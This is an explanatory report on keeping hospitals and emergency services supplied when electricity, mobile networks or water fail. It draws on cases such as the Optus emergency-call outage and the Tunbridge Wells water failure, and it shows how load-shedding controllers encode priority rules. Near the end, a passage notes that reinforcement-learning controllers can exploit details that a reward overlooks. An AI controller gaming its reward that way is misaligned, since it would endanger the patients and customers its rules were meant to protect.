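Priority settings do not help if every mast within range has lost power. Based on Ofcom's figures on backup power, at least 80% of British mast sites in the affected area would lose power before the end of a nominal three-hour rota cut, unless their feeders stayed on. A neighbouring mast may still provide some coverage, but it would have to serve more people from further away.

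After its wildfire shutoffs, California set a stricter rule. In 2020, its utility regulator required mobile companies to provide 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of fire. Fitting every British mast to that standard would be expensive, and some rooftops could not carry the batteries or a generator. Upgrading only a few masts that together cover most of an area would make more sense. Operators can also make batteries last longer by switching off the equipment that adds capacity and keeping the lower-frequency signals that reach furthest.

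Protecting a hospital's feeder does not necessarily protect the mobile masts its staff use, because they may be on other feeders. A planner could check this by marking a load block as switched off on a map and counting the masts that would still reach the hospital, the ambulance station and the homes of people with medical equipment.

### The fire crew with a data limit

In the summer of 2018, the Santa Clara County Fire Department in California sent a vehicle, OES 5262, to help fight the Mendocino Complex, then the largest wildfire in the state's modern history. The vehicle helped coordinate the response over a Verizon data connection. Urgent Communications' *California county calls data throttling of firefighters ‘ridiculous’* reports that this work needed 5 to 10 gigabytes a day, while the plan allowed 25 gigabytes a month at full speed. At that rate, the allowance would last two and a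 half to five days.

After that, Verizon slowed the connection to about 1/200 of its normal speed. StateScoop reported that the usual download rate was 50 megabits per second, so the crew was left with about 0.25. At that rate, the crew could download only 2.7 gigabytes in 24 hours, about half of what the vehicle needed on a light day.

The crew noticed the slow connection immediately and told Verizon, but the problem had already come up in an email to a Verizon sales representative on 29 June, about four weeks before the fires began. The company confirmed that it was slowing the connection and suggested a plan that cost more than twice as much, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from court documents. The department had thought its existing plan was unlimited.

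Verizon said its practice was to lift such limits when emergency crews asked, admitted that it should have done so here, and blamed a mistake in customer support. The exception depended on the person who received the complaint recognising an emergency and having the authority to act. Higher priority on the mast would not have helped, because the limit was in the account and applied even when the mast had little traffic.

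The facts come mainly from a sworn declaration by the fire chief, Anthony Bowden. KQED reported that he wrote it to support a lawsuit to restore net neutrality rules, which restrict how internet providers treat different traffic. Those rules might not have helped either, because they did not generally ban data limits in a plan the customer had bought.

Within days of the publicity, Verizon removed speed limits for emergency crews on the West Coast and in Hawaii. A 2019 California law then prohibited mobile companies from slowing an emergency agency's account during a declared emergency, once the agency had notified them. The law is firmer than a customer-service practice, but a crew could still lose time if nobody sends the notice. It would be safer to mark the account in advance so that the limit never applies, and to settle any extra charges afterwards.

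### The Optus network change that blocked emergency calls

On 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile company, blocked hundreds of calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, while ordinary calls mostly worked. Section 19 of Australia's emergency call rules already required phone companies to carry emergency calls to the point where the emergency call service takes over, as set out in *Proposed amendments to the Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2026) by ACMA, the telecoms regulator. The rules make an exception when something beyond a company's control seriously affects its technical ability to carry the call, but this failure came from a change Optus had planned.

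The change was a firewall upgrade at an exchange in South Australia, carried out by Optus's contractor, Nokia. Optus's board later commissioned a review by Kerry Schott, and TelSoc published a detailed account of its findings. The upgrade did not require isolating the call gateway, but an Optus engineer decided to do so as a precaution. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not include diverting traffic first, and three peer reviews missed the omission. The work also bypassed a deeper engineering review because Nokia had classified it as having "no impact".

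When Nokia locked the gateway, ordinary calls failed briefly and then went through by another route. Each emergency call needed a new registration, and many phones did not find a working route. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 connected by another route within Optus and 66 through a rival network. The other 455 (75%) never connected.

The usual fallback to any available network, known in Australia as "camp-on", also mostly failed, connecting only 66 (about 13%) of the 521 calls that found no route within Optus. One likely reason was a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 to help one Google phone retry faster after failed emergency calls, while other Australian networks used 150 to 600 seconds. In laboratory tests with the short timer, some Apple and Samsung phones took 40 to 60 seconds to reach another network, according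 to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. Schott thought few callers would wait that long in silence. The tests do not show how many of the other 455 calls would have connected with a longer timer.

Optus took more than 13 hours to recognise the failure, even though its systems produced warnings almost immediately. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* gives a timeline, in eastern Australian time, from the company's submission to a Senate inquiry.

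| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:17 | Nokia began locking the gateway |
| 00:18 | The first emergency call failed |
| By about 00:50 | Nokia and Optus had each opened a ticket about possible call failures |
| From 10:13 | At least five customers told the call centre they could not reach Triple Zero |
| 13:15 | The South Australian ambulance service began contacting Optus |
| 13:51 | Optus declared a major incident |
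| 14:31 | The last emergency call failed, and Nokia unlocked the gateway |

Engineers attributed the early alerts to the planned work. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the drop in the affected states. Call centre staff followed a script and asked customers only about immediate danger, so they did not pass on the customers' reports. Optus tested an emergency call only after the ambulance service contacted it. A test call through the affected gateway just after midnight could have revealed the fault within minutes.

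Even after the repair, Optus did not know how many people had been unable to reach Triple Zero. Its first estimate was ten calls. Nokia's data showed no failed calls because the calls had not reached the part of the network that normally records them. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, noticed nothing unusual and learned of the outage from Optus's press conference the next day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. A monitoring system that counts failures only among received calls cannot detect this kind of outage. To detect it, the system needs to compare call numbers with those expected for that region and hour, and make its own test calls.

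Early reports linked the outage to four deaths. Optus later put the number at two, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

Schott blamed carelessness and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software reliability blog post, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway carried out the approved procedure correctly. It also criticises the review for not finding out why people chose that procedure or trusted the "no impact" label. The criticism is persuasive because telling staff to be more careful would not have corrected an instruction that three reviewers had already approved. An automatic block on locking a gateway that still carries emergency calls would have worked even if everyone made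 the same mistake.

### What changed in Australia

Optus returned its timer to 600 seconds. New rules, described in ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, took effect on 1 November 2025. Carriers must test that emergency calls get through, including by camp-on, and share information about outages with emergency services. If a mast loses all connection to its core network and cannot carry emergency calls, the carrier must "wilt" it, or stop it from connecting to phones, so that they look for another network.

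Wilting would probably not have helped on 18 September, because the masts were still connected to the core network and carrying ordinary calls. To cover that case, masts would have to wilt whenever emergency calls failed, even if ordinary calls still worked. But this would cut off ordinary calls too, and a false alarm could do a lot of harm. It would be reasonable to require two failed test calls and a check that a rival network covers the area before software could switch a mast off.

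The government also strengthened its oversight through a law, in force since 31 October 2025, that gave statutory powers to a Triple Zero Custodian within the communications department. The Custodian can have ACMA order phone companies to provide information or take certain actions, with penalties of up to A$30 million for each breach, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025). The Custodian had already run a simulation with 130 participants on 20 October, and one of the resulting actions was to develop a shared platform for live network data.

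In July 2026, ACMA (2026) took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and carry their calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, for a theoretical total of about A$251 million. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over a national outage in November 2023, but this evidently did not prevent the second failure. A Telstra outage on 8 July 2026 also affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*.

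The Senate inquiry recommended mandatory roaming between Australian networks, so that customers could make any call on a rival network when their own failed. Labor senators doubted that this was the best way to improve access to Triple Zero, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a separate inquiry into mobile services. Roaming could overload the network still working, which would then need the same barring and priority rules used on any crowded mast.

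ACMA's proposed amendments would tighten the rules on phones that cannot reach emergency services through both their own network and a rival's. A company that found such a phone in use would have to warn the phone's owner within five business days, and cut off all service 35 days after the warning if nobody had fixed or replaced the phone. The owner would lose service on a phone that still worked for ordinary calls, but would learn of the fault before an emergency.

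## Priority when water supply or pressure falls

Like a feeder, a water main serves every building connected to it, so a company can rarely spare one customer by closing valves. But a company can deliver water by lorry, unlike electricity or phone calls, so protecting a customer in a water shortage depends largely on deliveries. In a recent British failure, many of them came late.

### Pressure zones

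When a treatment works stops, the water that keeps taps running comes mostly from service reservoirs, which are covered tanks, often on a hill. They can empty sooner than expected. When pipes freeze and thaw, bursts and leaks drain the reservoirs, sometimes faster than companies can refill them, according to *2022 Freeze Thaw* (2023) by the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates drinking water quality in England and Wales.

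A **pressure zone** is a part of the network that takes its pressure from one reservoir, pump or valve. One bar of pressure lifts water about 10 metres. If a valve feeds a zone at 4 bar and a hospital stands 30 metres above it, the hospital gets 1 bar at ground level, ignoring friction in the pipes. That will fill a tank but won't reach the upper wards. If the company lowers the valve to 3 bar to save water, the houses beside the valve still have 3 bar but the hospital has no pressure. In effect, the zone has an unintended priority order based on altitude.

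During a severe drought, the City of Cape Town's *Day Zero and Water-related FAQs* (2018) warned residents that people on high ground could lose supply in the morning and evening peaks until demand fell again. They depended on neighbours lower down to use less.

Contaminated water can enter leaking pipes when the pressure inside falls below that of the wet soil outside. The water company may then have to tell everyone in the zone to boil their water, including any hospital it was trying to protect. A minimum pressure is therefore a better candidate for a hard constraint than any single customer's supply.

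### Why a valve cannot easily spare one hospital

Operators can change pump speeds, pressure-reducing valve settings and zone boundaries, close valves to isolate a street, or inject water from tankers. An automated pressure controller usually adjusts a reducing valve to hold a target pressure at one sensor, often at the highest or most distant point of the zone. If a hospital is higher than the sensor, the controller can meet its target while the hospital's supply fails.

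Lowering the pressure reduces both leakage and household use. Leakage is roughly proportional to pressure, so halving the pressure roughly halves leakage. The flow from an open tap varies with the square root of pressure, so it falls by about 29%. Household use falls by less than 29% because toilet cisterns still fill to the same volume, only more slowly.

If the main passes 40 side streets before it reaches the hospital, closing the valve at the start of the main cuts off the hospital too. To keep the hospital supplied, crews would have to close 40 side valves, most of them by hand, and houses connected directly to the main would still have water. Electricity companies have the same difficulty when a hospital is at the far end of a feeder. A water company also has to keep the whole main at the pressure the hospital needs, so every leak along it continues.

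The water company can open a boundary valve to bring in water from a neighbouring zone, if that zone has any to spare. It can also pump water into the network from tankers, but it cannot control which customers get that water. One customer might draw 150 litres and another none, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Security and Emergency Measures Event* (2026).

Delivering water directly to a hospital's own tank or pipes protects it more reliably. In its *Sensitive customers response levels*, Affinity Water promises hospitals and prisons a site-specific tanker plan. Care homes and hospices are in the second tier and get tankers, a static tank or bottled water. Schools and day-care centres are in the third and get a static tank or bottled water.

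### From appeals to bottled water

In a drought, a water company can work through its measures over months. British companies must write a drought plan every five years, according to the Environment Agency's *Drought*. Southern Water's *Drought plan 2022 non technical summary* (2025) has four levels, from impending drought to emergency drought. But when a treatment works fails, the company may have to go straight to the last of its measures.

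| Step | Hospitals and dialysis | Firefighting | Registered vulnerable customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to save water | Normal supply | Normal supply | Normal supply |
| Bans on hoses, then on other non-essential uses | Health uses continue | Continues | Essential uses continue, and some customers may be exempt from a hose ban |
| Lower pressure | Upper floors and slow-filling tanks are at risk | Hydrants deliver less, so crews may ask for the pressure back | Lose pressure with their neighbours |
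| Rotating supply | Spared if the valves allow it, otherwise dependent on tanks | Crews bring water into areas that are off | Lose supply with their neighbours |
| Tankers and bottled water | First call on tankers, if the site can take them | Tankers, ponds or mains elsewhere | Home deliveries, if the company knows they need them |

Rotating cuts work less well for water than for electricity. Households fill baths and buckets before their supply is cut, which reduces the saving. Emptying and refilling the pipes can also burst them, stir up sediment and let contamination in. A water company therefore has good reason to try lowering the pressure first.

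California's Water Code requires larger urban suppliers to plan for six levels of shortage, from up to 10% to more than 50%. The plans must also cover sudden interruptions, such as a regional power cut. When a supplier declares a shortage emergency, its restrictions must give particular consideration to domestic use, sanitation and fire protection. This rule ranks types of use, so the supplier has to decide how it applies to a particular hospital.

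Under Britain's government emergency rules, by contrast, a company whose pipes fail must make at least 10 litres of drinking water available per person per day for the first five days, and 20 litres after that. The electricity code has no equivalent minimum for every household. The water company must also identify and prioritise vulnerable customers and sites. According to the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, alternative supplies should be available within 24 hours. However, most businesses have no guarantee of alternative water, according to *What to expect if a water or sewerage incident affects your business* by CCW, the consumer body for the water industry.

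Ten litres is far too little for dialysis. At a typical flow of half a litre a minute, a four-hour session uses 120 litres of purified water, and additional water is lost in purification. The UK government's *Water supply interruptions or outages* advises anyone whose medical device needs water to make a plan with their care team. A registered home dialysis patient who receives only the standard bottles would have to get treatment elsewhere.

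### Cape Town's plan to turn off most taps

After three very dry years, Cape Town prepared in early 2018 to shut off the piped supply to most homes. The City of Cape Town's *Response to Cape Town's Drought* (2018) set out three phases. In the first, already under way, the city lowered pressure and limited supply. The second, known as Day Zero, would begin when the dams fell to 13.5% of capacity. The third would apply once the dams were empty, leaving only groundwater, springs and bottled water for drinking.

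The city published no timetable of outages for the first phase. According to Daily Maverick (2017), the city said it had to run the network flexibly to avoid damage. It also fitted more than 2,000 devices a week to limit how much water individual heavy users could draw. Unlike a zone valve, each device restricts a single property, and it can leave the household some water instead of cutting it off.

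On Day Zero, residents would have collected 25 litres a day each from about 200 sites. For the city's 4 million people, that is 100 million litres a day, less than a quarter of its target at the time of 450 million litres. Each site was to serve about 20,000 people from just over 50 taps. With 50 taps open for 12 hours, each would have had to run continuously at about 14 litres a minute.

The city meant to keep these places connected, where possible:

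- hospitals, clinics, old age homes and children's homes
- police stations, fire stations and prisons
- densely populated informal settlements, where disease could spread quickly and many people already used shared standpipes
- strategic commercial and industrial areas, to protect jobs.

Exempting the informal settlements would have required little water. They used about 4% of the city's supply, while formal housing used 66%, according to a Harvard case study. Exempting the commercial areas is harder to justify on health grounds, although closing every workplace would also have caused hardship. The city planned to monitor water use in the exempt places, because people there could have kept using water freely while others queued.

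The phrase "where possible" did not settle which sites would keep their water. The city's own answers listed old age homes both among the sites to stay connected and among those that tankers would supply. Presumably the outcome for each home depended on its pipes. Keeping a fire station connected would also have done little for firefighting if the hydrants near a fire were dry. Cape Town never had to find out how many of these sites it could keep connected, because residents cut their use and winter rain refilled the dams.

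### The failure in Tunbridge Wells

On 29 November 2025, taps began to run dry in Tunbridge Wells, in south-east England. Water at South East Water's Pembury treatment works had become too cloudy for the company to rely on disinfection, so its systems automatically shut down treatment, according to *Customer Experiences of South East Water Supply Incidents in Nov/Dec-25 and Jan-26* (2026), by CCW and the industry's economic regulator, Ofwat. The service reservoir drained, affecting up to 60,170 people.

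The shutdown was a hard constraint that worked as intended, but it left the town without water, even for flushing toilets. On 3 December the company restarted the works outside the normal limit on cloudiness and told customers to boil their drinking water. South East Water's *Water supply interruptions in December 2025 and January 2026* credits this decision with reducing the number of customers affected from 26,000 to 6,500. The decision was sensible, since boiling replaced much of the protection the company had given up. An outage plan could have specified in advance when to do this and who should approve it, but the company had none for Pembury.

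The Drinking Water Inspectorate concluded that the failure was foreseeable and preventable. The reservoir had dropped below 40% three times since August. Tankers started topping it up on 27 November, two days before the taps ran dry, so the company had some warning. Its bottled water stations still provided well under 10 litres for each person without supply.

| Date | Litres needed | Litres from bottled water stations | Share |
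|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 564,000 | 14,760 | 3% |
| 30 November | 576,000 | 226,320 | 39% |
| 1 December | 576,000 | 163,344 | 28% |
| 2 December | 336,000 | 258,792 | 77% |
| 3 December | 576,000 | 183,024 | 32% |

The actual gap was probably somewhat smaller, because these figures leave out home deliveries and some people had water for part of the day. But the Inspectorate did not accept the company's claim to have exceeded the requirement. The company had counted water meant only for sanitation, as well as tankers that were supplying hospitals.

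Two hospitals stayed open throughout, with tankers assigned to them. The town's kidney treatment centre had to close, and patients, some of them critically ill, travelled to London for dialysis. The company told MPs that it could not supply the centre by tanker because the site lacked the right injection point. Fitting one in advance might have kept the centre open. The company put hospitals with emergency departments in its first tier and other hospitals in its second, and the centre seems to have fitted neither.

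South East Water at first delivered water only to the 1,736 of 4,399 customers on its priority register whose records showed that they could not collect it. It missed the 24-hour deadline for 106 homes in that group. The register grew by 645 customers during the event, as people contacted the company, their MP or the local emergency partnership. The company had revalidated the register earlier in 2025, but checking existing entries does not identify people who should be on the register and are not.

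Care homes fared badly too. According to the company's figures, all of them received their first delivery on 3 December. Other evidence suggests that some had water earlier but not enough, and the fire service had to supply six homes. Staff at the bottled water stations told some home carers that they could collect water for only one household per visit, although each carer might look after several people.

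Deliveries did not always solve the problem. Each was usually 24 litres, in two packs weighing more than 12 kilograms each, and drivers left most of them at the front door. In the survey by CCW and Ofwat, a quarter of customers who received deliveries in this first incident struggled to get the water inside. Across this incident and another in January, around half of registered customers said they did not get the support they expected. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and some had registered for other help, such as large-print bills. However, the findings are consistent with the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025*, which reports that companies across England often define vulnerability too narrowly during incidents.

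In July 2026 South East Water agreed to a £30.5 million redress package in place of a proposed £22.5 million fine. The package includes £1 million for water supplies to critical settings, according to the company's *Ofwat undertakings*. The Morning Star's *Thousands in Kent continue to face water supply issues* (2026) reported that about 7,000 properties in the area had low pressure, intermittent supply or no water that month after an "instrument failure" at a treatment works.

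### How long a hospital's tank lasts

A hospital with its own tank has time to arrange tankers. The time is the volume stored divided by the rate at which the tank drains:

time = stored water ÷ (daily use − daily inflow from the mains)

Suppose a hospital has 400 beds and 240,000 litres of usable storage. It normally uses 600 litres per bed per day, but can cut this to 380 by postponing routine operations and closing its laundry.

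| Situation | Net drain per day | Time until empty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use, no inflow | 240,000 litres | 24 hours |
| Reduced use from the start | 152,000 litres | 38 hours |
| Normal use for 12 hours, then reduced | 240,000, then 152,000 litres | 31 hours |
| Reduced use, with 100,000 litres a day still arriving | 52,000 litres | 4.6 days |

Low pressure is much better for this hospital than none, because a ground-level tank can fill slowly overnight, when the neighbours use less water, even if the pressure is too low to reach the top floor. With early warning, the hospital can save water from the start instead of waiting until the tank is half empty, which makes the supply last seven hours longer.

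A 30,000-litre tanker would supply the hospital for three hours at normal use, which means eight loads a day, or for nearly five hours at reduced use, which means just over five loads a day. A bigger storage tank would make the hospital less dependent on tankers, but harmful bacteria can grow in water that stands too long, which limits how much a hospital can safely store.

### When the pumps lose power

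Most water networks need electricity to treat water and lift it into reservoirs. From there, gravity can keep taps running through a three-hour rota cut. Some high areas have no reservoir above them and rely on booster pumps, so they can lose pressure within minutes. Even with a full tank, a hospital may get little water to its upper floors if its pumps are not connected to its generator.

Power cuts stopped water supplies in several of the emergencies described earlier. Portuguese hospitals lost water in 2025 when electric pumps failed, a frequency relay cut mains electricity to a British treatment works in 2019, and the Texas power cuts of 2021 led to widespread boil-water orders. In January 2026, South East Water had a second major failure, which affected up to 69,000 properties in Kent and Sussex. Its chief executive, David Hinton, told a House of Commons committee that a thaw had raised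 demand while power problems from Storm Goretti and worsening raw water quality reduced supply.

In 2023, the Drinking Water Inspectorate recommended that the company review whether it needed contingency plans for every treatment works and zone, particularly for power interruptions. The company later ran a power-cut exercise, but in November 2025 it still had no outage plan for Pembury or the nearby Tonbridge works.

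A hospital could still lose water when the treatment works is protected under ESEC, because the booster station that serves the hospital may be on a different feeder, in a load block that is due to go off. To prevent this, a water company would need to trace the water supply to each critical site back through its pumps and give the electricity network operator the supply number for each pump.

Backup generators also fail to start, for example because of a flat battery or a faulty changeover switch. Suppose a company has 20 pumping stations, each with a generator that starts 98% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one generator does not start in a widespread power cut is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Staff have hours to bring a mobile generator if the station feeds a full reservoir, but customers of a booster station with no reservoir lose their supply almost at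 once. Companies should test generators most often at stations without storage, and install any second generator there.

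## Writing a protection rule into an automated controller

Software that cuts demand needs its protection rule as a calculation, and different ways of writing that calculation can disconnect different people. Suppose a local network has five feeders:

| Feeder | Load | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 MW | 900 |
| A | 5 MW | 2,500 |
| B | 4 MW | 2,000 |
| C | 6 MW | 3,000 |
| D | 3 MW | 1,500 |

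Together they use 26 MW, of which feeders A to D use 18 MW.

### Choosing feeders at the least harm

The controller has to find feeders that add up to the required cut and do as little harm as possible:

minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ R, where each xᵢ is 0 or 1

- **xᵢ** is 1 if the controller disconnects feeder *i* and 0 if it leaves the feeder on.
- **pᵢ** is the load on the feeder, in megawatts.
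- **R** is the required cut.
- **wᵢ** is the weight, a score for the harm of disconnecting that feeder.

The cut has to be *at least* R because feeders rarely add up to the exact amount. Each feeder's value has to be 0 or 1 because a circuit breaker can't disconnect part of a feeder. If fractions were allowed, the program would solve a 19 MW cut by disconnecting A to D and an eighth of the hospital's feeder. *Load Block Modeling in Distribution Systems* (2026) warns that fractional shedding is usually unrealistic unless every load has an advanced meter or remote switch.

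Most of the difficulty is in choosing the weights. Suppose the required cut is 8 MW and every megawatt counts equally. Disconnecting the hospital carries a penalty of 8 points, and so does disconnecting A and D. The two options tie, so the result may depend on the order of the feeders in a data file. A common tie-break would be worse, because it would select the hospital. According to *Development and Validation of a Scalable Fast Load Shedding Technique* (2021), which deals with industrial power systems, loads of equal priority are usually shed largest first, so that fewer loads go off.

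A rule that minimises the number of customers disconnected would also cut off the hospital, because its feeder has 900 customers while A and D have 4,000 between them. Large hospitals use a lot of power through very few accounts, so any such rule will tend to cut them off first. Engineers have used similar rules for automatic relays. *Chance-constrained allocation of UFLS candidate feeders under high penetration of distributed generation* (2022) describes one that disconnects the most load-dense circuits first to reduce disruption to customers.

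Even a purely technical objective favours some customers over others. A program that minimises the power lost in the wires will tend to cut off remote customers, as *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out, because power travels further to reach them.

A hard constraint fixes the hospital's *x* at 0, so the program cannot disconnect the hospital. For an 8 MW cut, it then disconnects A and D.

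### How large a penalty has to be

A designer could instead leave the hospital in the calculation and give it a high weight. Suppose the controller adds 1 penalty point for each megawatt of ordinary load that is off for an hour, and 9 points for each hour the hospital's feeder is off. In an 8 MW cut, switching off A and D adds 8 points an hour, which is less than 9, so the hospital stays on.

The same penalty fails to protect the hospital when the cut is 16 MW. No combination of A to D adds up to 16 or 17 MW, so keeping the hospital connected means disconnecting all four, for a total of 18 points an hour. Disconnecting the hospital, A and D cuts exactly 16 MW and totals 9 + 8 = 17 points, so the controller chooses that option.

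| Rule | 8 MW cut | 16 MW cut | 19 MW cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per megawatt | Hospital, or A and D | Hospital, A and D | Hospital, A and C |
| Fewest customers | Hospital | Hospital, A and D | Hospital, A and C |
| Penalty of 9 points an hour | A and D | Hospital, A and D | Hospital, A and C |
| Hard constraint | A and D | A, B, C and D | No solution |
| Strict priority order | A and D | A, B, C and D | Hospital, A and C |

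A penalty just above 8 points is enough for the 8 MW cut, but the 16 MW cut needs more than 10. This is a known problem with using weights to imitate a strict priority order. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that a large enough weight will reproduce the order, but in earlier results that weight depends on the right-hand side of the constraint, which here is the size of the cut. A penalty that worked in every past shortage could therefore fail in a bigger one. Aghajan, Jimenez-Aparicio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks*, add that operators may have to retune preset weights whenever the priority list or the shedding limits change, which is hard during an emergency.

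A penalty can also fail to protect a customer if the shortage lasts long enough. Suppose the designer adds 100 points each time the controller opens the hospital's breaker, however long it stays open. In an 8 MW shortage, keeping the hospital connected adds 8 points an hour, so the total passes 100 after 12.5 hours. Over three days it would reach 576, so a controller given a forecast of a three-day shortage would disconnect the hospital at the start.

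Applying a penalty for every hour the hospital is off only partly solves this. A designer might reasonably decide that each hour in a freezing house does more harm than the last. If the penalty for cutting ordinary load starts at 1 point per megawatt and rises by 0.1 every hour, the penalty for an 8 MW cut among ordinary customers will exceed 20 points an hour after 15 hours. The controller would then cut off a hospital with a fixed penalty of 20 points an hour.

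In this example, with ordinary load at a constant 1 point, any hourly penalty above 18 is safe because it exceeds the total penalty for disconnecting everyone else. More generally, with a large enough weight, the program breaks the limit only when it cannot keep it, according to *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015). *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) explains that the hard and soft versions have the same best solution whenever the hard constraint can be met. With a sufficiently large penalty, the controller would therefore spare the hospital in every cut up to 18 MW and still produce a solution at 19 MW.

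Choosing an enormous penalty creates a different problem, because many solvers stop by default once they are within about 0.01% of the best possible score. With a penalty of a million points, the best score for a 19 MW cut is 1,000,011, and 0.01% of that is about 100 points. The solver could therefore stop at 1,000,018, the score for disconnecting all five feeders, even though B and D could have stayed on.

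### Penalties used as a ranking in Australia and California

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses penalties to rank the limits in its dispatch software, which sets the output of power stations. Each penalty is a multiple of the highest price allowed in the market. Most penalties are higher than that price, so the software uses all available power, however expensive, before breaking a limit.

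AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), since updated, gives failing to meet demand a factor of 150. Limits that protect network equipment from damage after a fault have a factor of 360, so the software plans to shed load before violating them. Requirements for frequency reserves have factors between 4 and 10, so the software relaxes them before it sheds load.

AEMO also has to check whether several small penalties could add up to outweigh a larger one. The factors for the five reserve services that raise frequency total 37. AEMO chose 150 for load shedding partly because it is more than four times 37, so the software can give up all five services at four generating units before it sheds load. With five units the total would be 185, and the software could shed load first. For the same reason, an instruction from AEMO to a power station has a factor of 755, just above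 the combined 750 of two lower-ranked limits that could conflict with it. In one case AEMO knowingly ignored a cumulative effect to keep the numbers small, because it considered the conflict unlikely.

That approach is reasonable for rare market conditions but would be a poor way to protect a hospital. Even if the penalties are in the right order, the designer still has to add up every combination of lower-ranked harms that might occur together.

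Experienced operators also find mistakes after the software is in use. AEMO made three urgent changes to penalties in its separate Western Australian dispatch system in five weeks, according to *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*. On 30 October 2025 it raised several penalties to stop the software breaking safety limits. On 5 November it changed others because the software was shutting down plant that should have stayed on at minimum output. On 4 December it corrected the same kind of error in unusual cases and reversed part of the October change.

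In California, penalty prices gave some exports priority over customers inside the state. A presentation by the state's grid operator, CAISO (2020), shows that in August 2020, maintaining exports scheduled the day before took priority in real time over avoiding load curtailment. From 5 September, CAISO set this priority differently. Anyone reviewing a controller should work out the priority order its penalties imply and show it to the people responsible for the protected list, because it may not be the order they expect.

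### When no solution satisfies the constraint

When the required cut is 19 MW, the controller cannot satisfy the hard constraint, because feeders A to D total only 18 MW. Suppose the five feeders have lost their connection to the main grid and share 7 MW of local generation. If the controller does nothing while it waits for a better option, the 26 MW of demand will overload the generators and black out everyone, including the hospital. If it disconnects A to D, the hospital's feeder will still need 8 MW, which is 1 MW more than the generators can supply, and they will probably trip as well.

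On a large grid, reserves elsewhere might cover the missing megawatt for a while, but not if every local controller refused to cut its last megawatt for the same reason. AEMO's software faces a similar problem when its limits conflict. AEMO's *Dispatch information* calls a failure to solve "unacceptable", and penalties for breaking limits let the software find the next-best solution instead.

A strict priority order does this in two steps. The controller first checks whether any combination of A to D can provide the cut. If not, it cuts the hospital's 8 MW and looks for the least harmful way to cut the other 11 MW, which is to disconnect A and C and leave B and D connected. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (Pavlasek, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that in general no single continuous score can produce the right answer when ranked constraints conflict,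 but two calculations in sequence can. The five-feeder problem is easier because it has only 32 combinations, so a large enough penalty also works, but the two-step method avoids having to guess a weight.

The usual method solves a separate problem for each priority rank, which may take too long in an emergency if there are many ranks. Pavlasek and colleagues reduced this to two problems, the first of which finds the highest set of priorities that can still be met.

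Controllers for self-driving cars use the same idea. In one scenario in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), no trajectory past parked vehicles and pedestrians satisfied every rule, so the controller relaxed the minimum speed rule and kept the rest. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a structure that lets designers give some rules equal rank, with a weighted sum at one extreme and a strict order at the other. A utility could use this structure to put all hospitals above all glassworks without deciding in advance which hospital matters most.

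"Priority order" can also mean working down a list, which gives a different result. Under the definition that Aghajan and colleagues use, a controller may cut a load only if it also cuts everything less critical. To cut 19 MW, it would therefore have to disconnect all 26 MW. Once the hospital is off, keeping B and D off as well helps nobody, even if it looks fair to the hospital. A specification needs to state which meaning applies.

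The strict order could also make the controller switch the hospital off and on repeatedly if the required cut moved back and forth between 18 MW and 19 MW. At 18 MW only the hospital stays on, while at 19 MW the hospital is off and B and D are on. The controller should therefore have a minimum time between changes and a margin for measurement error.

The missing megawatt may also come from the hospital's own feeder. If the hospital and its neighbours use 1 MW less, disconnecting A to D is enough. ESEC already requires protected sites to reduce their consumption, so a controller should try this step before opening the hospital's breaker.

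### Protection rules for learned controllers

Some AI controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, usually in a simulator, and adjust to earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Adding a penalty to the reward for cutting the hospital's supply has all the problems above and some new ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a reward can overlook details that the policy then exploits, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in conditions unlike those in training.

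Four other methods offer more than a penalty, but their guarantees are very different:

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | Average harm stays within a set amount | Training succeeded, and real events resemble the simulated ones |
| Barrier function | A safety margin never falls below zero | The model is accurate, the margin starts positive, and a permitted action always exists |
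| Blocking | The controller never sends a forbidden command | The blocked list covers every command that could cut off the hospital, and a permitted action remains |
| Separate checker | Every command passes a safety test first | The checker's model covers the danger, and it has a safe replacement ready |

**Limits on expected cost.** A constrained Markov decision process has a second score, called the cost, alongside the reward. The policy maximises the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. Many training methods multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and adjust the weight until the policy meets the threshold.

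A limit on expected outage time can still allow one very long outage. Suppose the hospital may be off for an average of six minutes per shortage, or ten hours over 100 shortages. A policy that cuts off the hospital for ten hours in one shortage and never in the other 99 meets the limit exactly, even though an outage that long could endanger intensive care patients.

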